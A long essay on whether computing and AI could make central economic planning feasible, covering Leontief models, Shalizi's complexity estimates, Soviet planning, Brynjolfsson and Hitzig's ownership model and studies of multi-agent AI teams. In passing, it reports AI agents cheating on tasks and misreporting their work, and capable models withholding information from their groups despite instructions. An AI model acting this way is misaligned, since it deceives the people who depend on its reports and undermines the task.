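How much computing a plan takes depends on what it is for. The economist Wassily Leontief devised a relatively easy kind, which starts from a list of final goods and works out how much of everything the economy has to produce. The equation is

x = Ax + d,

where d is the final demand for each good, x is the total output of each, and A is a table that shows how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other.

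Take an economy that makes only coal and steel. A tonne of coal uses up 0.1 tonnes of coal and 0.2 tonnes of steel. A tonne of steel uses up 0.4 tonnes of coal and 0.2 tonnes of steel. People want 60 tonnes of coal and 40 tonnes of steel for final use, so

coal = 0.1 × coal + 0.4 × steel + 60,

steel = 0.2 × coal + 0.2 × steel + 40.

The solution is 100 tonnes of coal and 75 tonnes of steel. If people want 10 more tonnes of steel, the economy has to produce about 14 more tonnes of steel and 6 more of coal, because making steel uses both.

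A planner can also reach the answer in rounds. Producing the 60 tonnes of coal and 40 of steel takes a further 22 tonnes of coal and 20 of steel, which raises the totals to 82 and 60. Making those extra amounts takes 10.2 and 8.4 tonnes more, for totals of 92.2 and 68.4. The additions shrink by more than half each time, and the totals approach 100 and 75. This works as long as the economy doesn't use up more than it produces, which in the last section's terms means that every eigenvalue of A has a magnitude below 1.

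Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, two of Hayek's critics, argued that modern computers could plan a whole economy in detail with iterative methods like this. Most products need only a small fraction of the others as direct inputs, so most entries in A are zero. If 12 million products each need 100 others, one round takes 1.2 billion multiplications. A computer that does a billion multiplications a second would finish 30 rounds in 36 seconds.

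Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, considered a harder task and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Leontief's equation takes the list of final goods as given and allows only one recipe for each product, so planners can't use it to decide whether to build Mises's railway. Shalizi asked how long it would take to find the best of all possible plans, as Kantorovich had done for small problems. With the best general methods known at the time, the number of steps grew roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to decide.

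The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove. Shalizi generously supposed that a computer could find the best plan for 12 million quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a real plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places, the plan has 1,000 times as many quantities, and the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly 1,000 years. The same increase would lengthen the coal-and-steel type of calculation from 36 seconds to only ten hours. The two sides therefore disagree about computing partly because they are estimating the time for different tasks.

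Shalizi looked for shortcuts and found none that would make central planning feasible. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time. With any known method, computing only the prices and leaving the rest to managers is as hard as computing the whole plan. The economy can't be split into independent parts, because every part draws on the same limited supply of labour. Bargaining between pairs of traders, which is a market rather than a central plan, can approach a workable set of prices in a time that grows only as n², but the outcome depends on who happened to trade with whom.

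The thousand-year figure is less daunting than it was in 2012. A computer 1,000 times faster would finish within a year. A large data centre now has far more than 1,000 times the computing power of a 2012 desktop, although this kind of calculation is difficult to divide among many chips. The n^3.5 formula also describes the worst case, and real economies may be easier to solve.

Economies of scale are a harder problem for a planner. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with one passenger as with a hundred, and no general method can quickly solve problems with large numbers of all-or-nothing choices like whether to run that flight. Shalizi acknowledged that markets don't handle economies of scale well either, because economies of scale tend to produce monopolies.

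Shalizi also asked who would choose the points for ploughs and bed frames. A company can aim for profit, but a planner for a whole country has to compare the value of millions of goods, deciding, for example, how many towels are worth one nappy. Voters could not debate all these comparisons, and a dictator would have no real opinion about most of them. People may also dislike a plan they voted for once they have to live with it. Markets give continuous feedback through what sells and what doesn't, but Shalizi stressed that this feedback gives more weight to people with more money.

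Simulations have not settled the matter. Fernández Salguero tested a planner against two simulated markets with the same 150 sectors. In test worlds, the planner's average welfare loss was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the better market. But only the planner used the table of inputs, and in a typical world about 41% of sectors had no firm in the market version. Fernández Salguero therefore warned against reading the result as evidence that planning is superior.

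### One owner of everything

Central planning already happens inside every company. At a car maker, for example, managers decide which worker fits the doors. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms plan internally if markets work so well. He answered that using a market has costs, because people have to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts. A firm saves these costs by giving instructions. As it grows, its managers make more mistakes and lose track of more details, so it stops growing when organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as buying from outside.

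Coase's argument implies no fixed limit on the size of firms. If better technology makes managing cheaper but leaves the cost of contracts unchanged, firms should grow. Murray Rothbard argued in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) that firm size is still limited, because a firm that owned all capital would have no market prices to calculate with. His argument extends Mises's point that the branches of a large enterprise can keep meaningful accounts only because outside markets set the prices of what they use.

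Suppose an oil company spends $40 to extract a barrel of crude oil and $10 to refine it, then sells the products for $80, making a profit of $30. If other firms trade crude at $65, the company can see that its wells earn $25 a barrel and its refineries earn $5. If it bought every other oil company, nobody would trade crude any more. It could then set an internal price of $45, and its accounts would show the wells earning $5 and the refineries $25, although nothing physical had changed. The company could no longer use its accounts to decide where to invest.

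This is a real loss, but it doesn't make total ownership impossible. The owner could still compare plans directly, or calculate shadow prices from what it knows about its wells, refineries and customers. Its estimates would be worse wherever its data were poor, and no competitor would reveal its mistakes. These problems grow gradually as an owner buys more of the economy, and Rothbard's argument doesn't imply that production stops when the owner buys the last firm.

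An owner with simple goals would also avoid part of the problem. Mises and Hayek judged a planner by how well it served millions of people with different wants. An owner that cared only about building as many rockets as possible would need to know what towels are worth to people only so far as that helped keep its workers at their jobs. It could value a bar of steel by how many extra rockets the bar made possible. The owner would still have to find out what its factories could do, so Hayek's objection would still apply to the means of production. The analogy with a single owner therefore shows that total ownership is likely to be wasteful by the standards of the people living under it, and often by the owner's own standards, but it doesn't show how large the waste would be.

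### What Soviet planning shows

The Soviet Union is the longest large-scale test of these arguments, though an imperfect one. Its first five-year plan began in 1928. Planners allocated resources with balance sheets and manual calculation, a method that *Optimizing things in the USSR* calls "Kind of a trainwreck" in a heading. For each major product, they listed where supplies would come from and who would use them, then tried to make the two sides match. Changing one sheet upset others, as in the coal-and-steel example. Planners in that example who stopped after one round would order 82 tonnes of coal and 60 of steel when the economy needed 100 and 75.

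The central office planned at most a few thousand broad groups of products, rather than all 12 million individually, and left the details to ministries and factories. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev wrote that the state set 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and more than 90 million work quotas. He also recalled the economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that computers would take 30,000 years to finish a fully balanced plan for the next year. Maltsev was a committed opponent of socialism, so his account is not neutral.

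Targets encouraged the wrong behaviour. Maltsev described enterprises whose planned profit was a percentage of their costs, so a factory could double its profit by doubling its spending. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, gives the example of a manager judged by quantity, who does better to make ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones. But the reviewer notes that managers had strong reasons to meet their targets, from bonuses and promotion to fear of punishment, and that Spufford presents the main problem as allocation, because a good factory could stand idle if the right parts did not arrive.

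It is difficult to say how much of the damage each objection explains, because Soviet planners had slow computers or none, received distorted reports and knew little about local conditions, all at the same time. They also worked under a dictatorship that killed people who brought bad news, so planning itself did not cause every failure. The economy was never completely planned, either. Families sold food from private plots, factories traded favours to get parts, and people bought scarce goods on black markets. Rothbard and other followers of Mises argued that Soviet planners also relied on prices from world markets, which an owner of the entire world could not do.

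The results of Soviet planning were very uneven. Forced collectivisation of farming contributed to a famine that killed millions in the early 1930s. Yet the system also built heavy industry quickly, supplied an army that helped defeat Germany, and put the first satellite into orbit in 1957. It did best where the leadership had a few high priorities and could take resources from everyone else to meet them. It did much worse at supplying the variety of ordinary goods that consumers wanted, and growth slowed markedly from the 1970s. According to official figures that Maltsev cited, 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state shops by about 1990.

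Mises published his essay in 1920, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, after about 63 years of central planning. The economy's weakness was only one cause of the collapse, alongside political reform and national independence movements. Kochanowicz wrote that the system had seemed to work well for a time, at least from the point of view of the ruling bureaucracies. An inefficient central planner therefore kept control for decades, even though richer market economies surrounded it throughout.

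## Could AI make central direction of an economy work?

In 1962, the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to help Soviet planners, but the authorities balked at the cost, which Cosmos Institute puts at over a trillion dollars in today's money. Cheap computing has revived the idea of planning an economy by computer. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that the planned economy would grow, because access to so much data might let people "find the invisible hand of the market".

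Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a more careful case that AI favours central direction. They start by modelling something much smaller than a country, such as a chain of cafes, and ask who should own the cafes.

### Why ownership matters

Each cafe in a chain has a manager, and a head office coordinates the cafes. The managers and the head office all put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as when a manager spends evenings finding out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the income only afterwards, and each one's share depends partly on what they could earn without the others.

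The model divides the income according to the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory. Each party gets the average amount it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. In half of these orders, a given manager joins before head office. At that point, the manager can earn something only if they own their cafe. Managers therefore have more reason to get to know their customers if they own their cafes, because that knowledge still earns them income if they fall out with head office.

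The advantage of central ownership is that head office can make the cafes' decisions fit together. It also needs fewer lines of communication. A hundred managers form 4,950 pairs, while a head office needs only 100 links. Two numbers describe the balance between local and central ownership:

- λ (lambda) is the coordination gain. If λ is 1.5, a manager's extra effort produces 1.5 times as much when head office directs the cafes together.
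- α (alpha) is local autonomy, the share of the value of that effort that a manager could still produce without head office.

With two cafes, the Shapley rule gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager and head office can produce as a pair, and 1/2 to what the manager can produce alone. Central ownership multiplies the first by λ but removes the second. It therefore gives managers a stronger incentive if

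λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make a manager's effort more than 1.6 times as productive. Head office always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafes, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point about local knowledge. Suppose a cafe earns nothing without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and the manager can't pass this knowledge on. When head office bargains with one manager, owning the other cafe doesn't help, because neither of them knows how to run it. Central ownership then brings no coordination gain but still takes away the manager's ability to earn anything alone, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

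AI could reverse this result by making the knowledge transferable. It can read old paper records, learn skills from recordings of people at work, and find patterns that nobody had noticed. Hayek's shipper made a living from knowing about half-empty journeys, but a head office with detailed data can now know about them too. If the head office can own the knowledge along with the cafe, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

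### How many units the centre can handle

Head office also needs the capacity to use what it learns. For a larger chain, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership produces more in total if

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

N is the number of managers, each running one unit, such as a cafe. K is the number of units whose information head office can process in time for each round of decisions. λ and α have the same meanings as before. In the model, all managers are alike.

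In a chain with 100 managers and an α of 0.2, the Shapley rule now gives a weight of 0.49 to each manager's pairing with head office and 0.5 to the manager alone. Under local ownership, each manager's incentive is 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.59, which adds up to 59 for the whole chain. Under central ownership, the incentive is 0.49 × λ for each unit that head office can process and zero for every other unit. If head office can process only ten units, central ownership gives the larger total only when 4.9 × λ exceeds 59, which requires a λ above about 12.

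The zero is a harsh assumption, because a cafe that head office has no time to manage would probably still sell coffee. The last column of the table shows the results if such units keep operating but gain nothing from coordination.

| Units head office can process (K) | Coordination gain needed in the model | Gain needed if the other units carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
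| 50 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

On either assumption, AI that raised K from 10 to 100 would make central ownership much easier to justify, because central ownership would then only have to make a manager's effort about 20% more productive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can now read hundreds of pages at once, search very large collections of data, and give answers faster and more cheaply.

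### What the condition leaves open

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better when λ is below the threshold, for instance because head office's own investment matters far more than the managers'. A λ above the threshold shows that central ownership is better in the model, but not by how much. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also don't estimate λ or α for any real firm, so the formula can't yet be used to tell whether a given chain, let alone a country, has passed the threshold.

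The model compares only two arrangements, but a real company can own the building and set the prices while leaving the menu to the manager. It also applies the same λ to any unit that head office coordinates with others, although a cafe probably gains more from coordinating with its bakery than with another cafe 1,000 kilometres away.

The gap between the chain and a whole economy is bigger. The chain sells coffee for money in a market, so everyone can agree on how much it has earned. An owner of everything would have to decide for itself what counted as success, and in the model that decision has already been made. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, Goldfarb has "quibbles" with drawing sweeping conclusions from it about Hayek and command economies.

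### Forces that favour local control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, but they also describe forces that favour local control. AI systems learn less well from rare cases, so human radiologists, for example, keep an advantage with unusual scans. When milliseconds matter, a local machine can act before a distant centre replies. Contracts between machines will also be incomplete because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen, so a local AI system may need the right to decide for itself.

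Laws and people's preferences could also keep control local. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, and people may want a human judge or pilot even if a machine would do better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They add that centralisation may not rise steadily, since local decisions can work better in turbulent times.

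Goldfarb doubts that AI will mainly move knowledge towards the centre. In many franchises, headquarters holds the hard-won knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while local staff follow a manual. AI could give the owner of a single restaurant the forecasting and stock control that once required a large company. In the model, this would raise α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, a head office that could process all 100 units would need a coordination gain above 1.8 instead of above 1.2.

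This argument depends on many people having access to good AI. Goldfarb notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, and sees no specific reason why more powerful systems should spread less widely. However, a company or government that built a superintelligence might not share it. Local owners with ordinary AI would then gain some autonomy, but the centre would gain far more capacity.

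### Replies from the Austrian school

Economists of the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, have written many replies to the idea of AI planning since 2022. Some concede a good deal about computing. Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, argues that Mises was wrong to focus on a common unit of account, because an algorithm can work out what a set of resources could produce without one. The dispute is now mostly about what the planner could know. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026), even an AI company, Thinking Machines, argues that planners fail because the knowledge they need is local, short-lived and hard to put into words, not because they lack intelligence.

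One reply is that people often don't have preferences until they face a choice, so a planner can't collect those preferences beforehand. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) uses an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Most people couldn't say what they would pay for a can of sparkling water if asked out of the blue. They find out at an airport, where a can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or at a cafe after walking five miles on a hot day.

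Kiesling thinks AI assistants will shift this difficulty rather than remove it. In Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind*, she describes a household whose AI agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating overnight. The family has to tell the agent what it wants, but may discover what it wanted only when it objects to the result. A planner that used AI to ask millions of people what they want would face the same problem.

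Instead of asking people what they want, a planner could stock the shops and watch what people choose to buy, as in Lange's scheme. Davidson accepts that AI can forecast from past sales that cold drinks will sell well on a hot day. Unformed preferences are therefore a serious problem for a planner that fixes everyone's rations in advance, but less so for one that runs shops and adjusts quickly.

Planning for products that nobody has seen is harder. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, although its market research suggested that people didn't want a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data about what customers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because the product helped create the demand. *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (Conversable Economist, 2023) quotes the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, who similarly call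 the market "a social learning process".

The Walkman is an awkward example for opponents of central direction, since Sony's co-founder Akio Morita pushed it through against the rest of the company, and a central planner could make the same kind of bet. With competition, though, another company could still have tried if Morita had said no. A planner could copy this by funding rival teams and letting them pursue ideas it expected to fail, but it would be giving up some central control to learn from them.

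Some Austrian economists go further and argue that AI could never do what entrepreneurs do. Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that entrepreneurs create new goals, and that neither AI nor careful planning can replace this. Davidson calls AI "entirely backward looking" because it learns from past data. That view is hard to defend after 2026, when AI systems solved mathematical problems whose solutions weren't in anyone's data. But only customers can show whether a new product is worth making, so even an inventive planner would need to test its products with them.

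Incentives are another difficulty. Megger points out that planners, unlike private owners, don't risk their own assets when they decide badly, and factory managers may still have reasons to mislead them. AI could check a factory's reports against its electricity use or satellite images, but managers would learn which signals the planner watched. Replacing the managers with AI systems might not solve the problem either. AI agents have cheated on tasks and misreported what they did, contrary to Davidson's earlier claim that machines are "simply not opportunistic".

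Fernández Salguero simulated 1,500 people who told a planner how much they needed and were penalised if their claims didn't match an audit. Those who exaggerated ended up worse off on average, and the audit caught 91% of them. But the test was easy to pass, because nobody could tamper with the audit and everyone exaggerated at the same time. Each person's share depended on how their claim compared with the average, so exaggerating together cancelled out much of the gain. A real planner would have to worry about one factory exaggerating while the others told the truth.

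### An economy that changes as AI spreads

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) that computing power can't solve the planner's problem because it also makes the economy more complex. Firms and households will use AI to make their own decisions, so a planning system would have to predict other AI systems nearly as capable as itself.

The Brynjolfsson–Hitzig formula shows how this could happen. Suppose AI lets head office process 100 units instead of ten, but also creates enough new businesses to raise the number of units from 100 to 1,000. The coordination gain needed would still be about 12.

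Tabarrok assumes that no AI will be far ahead of the others. This is reasonable for competing companies, but people who worry about a superintelligence taking control imagine one that is far ahead. An actor that had a large lead, or owned every advanced system, wouldn't face rivals as capable as itself. People would still react to its plans, but at human speed.

Moreno-Casas, Espinosa and Wang (2022) argue more generally in *The Political Economy of Complexity* that complete control of an economy is impossible, because the planner is part of the economy and its actions change what it is trying to predict. Cass Sunstein, as summarised in *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), also doubts that AI can predict systems whose parts influence one another. Both arguments count against perfect planning, but a planner that accepts errors and corrects them might still do well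 enough for many purposes. A central bank, for example, can influence inflation even though its actions change the economy it forecasts.

Prices may be useful even when every participant is a machine. Knowledge Problem reports a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which everybody used an AI agent. The agents got in one another's way, and welfare fell by 88%. They didn't develop prices on their own, but most of the gains returned once the researchers introduced a price mechanism. But the simulation didn't include a central planner for comparison. The result also fits Lange's scheme in one respect, because somebody outside the market had to set up the price system.

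Acemoglu (2023) instead worries that a planner with excellent information might use it badly. He argues that Stalin had enough information to avoid the famine of the early 1930s, in which about five million Ukrainians died, but used that information to extract as much grain as possible. Better AI would have made the policy more effective without making it more humane.

### What technology has done inside firms

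Companies began using computers to centralise decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system and used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan."

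Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987, a private satellite network showed its head office what every shop was selling. By 1991, another system was writing restocking orders for each shop and sharing sales data with suppliers. Central managers rather than local ones decided what each shop would stock and how much. But Walmart buys from competing suppliers, and its customers can shop elsewhere, so it gets prices and warnings from outside that the owner of everything would not have. Supporters of planning often cite Walmart as proof that planning works at the scale of a national economy, but this difference weakens their case.

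General Motors had less success in the 1920s. Its head office had elaborate controls over its divisions, but a downturn in 1924 revealed that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, quickly set up a system of reports from dealers and paid another firm for data on new registrations. Davidson takes this as evidence that planning inside a company depends on information from outside markets. It is also an example of a central office getting the information it lacked by collecting better data, which is what supporters of AI planning expect to happen.

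Broader figures fit the idea that technology favours large firms. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Across the private sector, the share held by the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invested more in information technology also grew larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

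These figures measure how much large firms sell, not who makes the decisions inside them. A large company can leave most choices to its branches. Weak competition policy and cheap imports could also have helped large firms, so technology isn't the only possible cause.

In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied how two kinds of technology relate to who makes decisions in American and European manufacturing firms. Software that gave people better access to information was associated with more local authority. Plant managers had more freedom in firms that used planning software to bring their data together, and production workers had more freedom in firms that used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both managers and workers had less freedom in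 firms that used internal networks, which made communication easier.

This is because employees pass a problem up to their boss when they can't solve it themselves. Better information lets them solve more problems on their own, while better communication makes it easier to ask. AI improves both, so a technician can ask a model how to repair a machine without calling head office, but head office can also use a model to read every technician's report and send back instructions. The 2014 findings are therefore not enough to predict whether AI will shift decisions towards employees or towards head office, and the answer may vary with how each company uses it.

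Research on AI itself has mostly measured the size of organisations, not who holds authority within them. Tania Babina and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024) that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment, mainly by developing new products. This growth was concentrated among firms that were already large. By contrast, Goldfarb cites a field experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He also points to platforms such as Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which give millions of small sellers advanced tools while leaving them to run their own businesses. The platforms keep some central power, though, because they set the fees and rules and can remove sellers.

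Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call for research into whether firms that adopt AI then centralise their decisions. So far, the evidence from firms shows only that one office can direct thousands of similar shops in detail when sales data arrive quickly and the goods are standard. It doesn't show that one office could also direct all the suppliers, customers and competitors.

### A planner against two simulated markets

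The 150-sector simulation that Fernández Salguero published in June 2026 compares planning and markets more directly. Its planner received demand figures that were off by about 3%, solved Leontief's equation and then prioritised essential goods. In the simpler of two markets, firms changed their output and prices over ten rounds. The second added smoother prices and more protection against shortages.

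Each system received a loss score that combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and administrative cost. Lower scores are better. The held-out worlds were not in the main round of tests.

| Result | Planner | Improved market | Simpler market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten training worlds | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Average loss in five held-out worlds | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
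| Essential demand left unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 67% | 78% |

The planner won in every world and under all 25 ways of weighting the failures. Fernández Salguero also had a program search for conditions in which the planner would do worse than the improved market, but it found none. The closest case was a severe supply shortage, where the planner's loss was 0.24 and the market's was 0.32. The search took only 18 steps for each type of world, so it could easily have missed a weakness.

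Fernández Salguero concedes that the design gave the planner large advantages besides sole use of the table of inputs. The program assigned just 140 firms to sectors at random, which left about two-fifths of the sectors without a firm, and no firm could move into an empty sector however high the price rose. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so that part of its score could never get worse. Four of the five types of world held out for testing had already appeared in training.

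These choices matter a great deal in the fuel crisis. The planner had a rule that raised the supply of essential goods to at least 94% of demand wherever capacity allowed, while the markets had no emergency reserves or rationing. A market economy with a strategic fuel reserve might have done far better, so the comparison is more a test of the rule about essential goods than of planning.

The simulation also takes for granted most of what the Austrian economists dispute. The planner starts with the full list of products, the production methods and each sector's capacity, and it receives an average of the hidden local information. Nobody invents anything, because innovation appears only as a penalty in the loss score. The program solved Leontief's equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, and that speed is the result that carries over best to real economies.

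Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer test in which planners and firms would face the same production network. Firms could enter new sectors, and both sides would have to pay for information and discover new products. An independent team would design some of the test worlds after the rules were fixed. Fernández Salguero expects the planner would probably no longer win every time.

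## What happens when many AI agents are run from one centre?

Teams of AI agents are a cleaner test of central direction than firms or simulated economies. The members can all be copies of one model with the same instructions, so a planner doesn't have to guess their goals or pay them to work, and researchers can count every message. In many such teams, one agent, called the orchestrator, splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results.

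### Why teams pay a coordination cost

An agent working alone keeps what it has read and tried in its context, the text that a model can take into account at once. In a team, each agent has its own context, and the others learn what is in it only through messages. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens of documents and sends a 500-token summary, its teammates get half a percent as much text, and the summary may leave out details they need. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Coordination cost is the broader term for the time and computation that several decision-makers use to keep one another informed, and the errors that result.

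A centre reduces the number of links, as it did for the chain of cafes. If n agents all talk to one another directly, they need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 499,500 for 1,000 agents. Connecting them through a central orchestrator takes only n links. This also greatly reduces the total amount of reading, but not the load on the busiest reader. When 1,000 agents all read one another's reports, each of them reads 999. With an orchestrator, most agents read only their own instructions, but the orchestrator has to read 1,000 reports.

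If 1,000 agents each send a 1,000-token report, the reports total a million tokens per round. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) limited each agent's input to 272,000 tokens, enough for 272 such reports. With a layer of intermediate agents, one orchestrator could cover 272 × 272 agents, or about 74,000. But it would read only 272 summaries, each condensing 272 reports into 1,000 tokens, which leaves fewer than four tokens per agent.

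Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, of which 90 can be divided among n agents, and an orchestrator needs six minutes to read each agent's report. The job then takes

10 + 90/n + 0.1n hours.

Thirty agents finish the job in 16 hours, the shortest possible time. With 900 agents, it takes about 100 hours again, because the orchestrator spends 90 of those hours reading.

Even if reading took no time, the ten hours that can't be divided would still limit the team. This is Amdahl's law, a standard result about computers with many processors. If a share p of the work can be divided, n agents can speed it up by a factor of at most

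1/((1 − p) + p/n).

If 90% of the work can be done in parallel (p = 0.9), five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than ten times as fast.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on coding jobs with 20 parts each. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median speed-up over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents chose their own parts, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents in these self-organising teams overwrote one another's files and started on parts before the code they depended on was ready. The teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the work. They did lose less time waiting for slow members, because a faster agent could pick up unfinished work.

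These results favour a centre, at least for small teams. But the researchers assigned the work themselves and already knew how the parts depended on one another, so the comparison leaves out the effort of working out a good plan. Assigning the work in advance also didn't help much with jobs whose parts had to be done in sequence. Teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on those jobs and were only 1.13 times as fast.

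### Which tasks suit a team

Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- separate agents whose answers a program simply joined together
- agents that debated with one another
- agents under an orchestrator
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

No team had more than four agents, and each had roughly the same overall limit on working steps as the single agent.

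The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, single agents scored 34.9% on average and orchestrated teams scored 63.1%, which is 80.8% higher. This work is easy to divide, because one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, single agents scored 56.8%, orchestrated teams 28.2%, and separate agents 17.0%, which is 70% lower than single agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team split these three steps between three agents, giving the recipe to one, the stock check to another and the crafting to a third, and spent much of its budget on messages between them. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

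Checking the work seemed to help. By one measure, separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams whose orchestrator checked the results amplified them 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, but teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The error measure also didn't significantly improve predictions of a team's score once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors.

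Compared with single agents, orchestrated teams used 285% more tokens, debating teams 263% more, and hybrid teams 515% more. An orchestrator therefore saved no tokens over debate at this size, which is unsurprising because four agents form only six pairs.

Kim and colleagues also found that once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to lower the score. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they describe this threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. On a set of office tasks, single agents averaged 62.9% but debating teams still did 5.6% better, so better models don't necessarily make teams pointless. Teams can also fail to help when single agents score below the threshold. On command-line tasks, single agents averaged only 34.4%, but orchestrated teams did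 19.2% worse.

### Is it teamwork or just more attempts?

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, objects to the 45% threshold because no universal threshold appears when the team and the single agent get the same number of reasoning tokens. The point at which teams stop helping depends on the structure of the task. *PACE* also argues that a proper test would need more questions. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks in two of their six sets, so a single task moved the score by five percentage points.

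The test should also measure scores as odds. If teamwork always doubled the odds of success, it would raise a score of 35% to 52%, but a score of 80% only to 89%. In percentage points, the benefit of teamwork would seem to shrink as models improved, even though its effect on the odds had stayed the same.

*PACE* is mainly about a different problem, which is that a team usually gets more attempts at a question than the single agent it is compared with. In one of the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote over five separate answers, without discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. The vote also took less computation, since the debate began with the same five answers.

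Teams of agents scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents that could take several samples or had a similar budget. This average may not apply to all teams, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and many of the comparisons involved debates over a shared question rather than large jobs that agents could divide.

Debate adds so little partly because processing a text, like processing a measurement, can't add information to it. If every agent starts from the same text and can't consult outside sources, discussion is just one way to use more computation. Discussion can add information only when the agents know different things.

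Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested that case with a small open model. Five agents all saw some clues that pointed to a wrong answer, and each also had private clues that pointed to the right one. They scored 7.7% when they voted without talking and 18.2% after discussion, both below the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the clues scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. All five agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of the questions. A stronger model would probably share more, but the result is a good argument for putting all the evidence in one context whenever it fits.

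More capable models don't always share more, however. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a test in which groups using OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups using the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing improved their results. So a planner whose workers are all machines may still have to think about incentives.

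### From eight agents to a thousand

Some researchers report that a team of agents improves as it grows and then gets worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight agents speak in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far. Teams of larger open models tended to show this pattern, while teams of small models mostly got worse as they grew.

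To test whether longer conversations alone caused the decline, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length. On abstract algebra, one model's score still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. This evidence is thin, because they asked 17 questions three times each and the fall is a difference of four answers out of 51.

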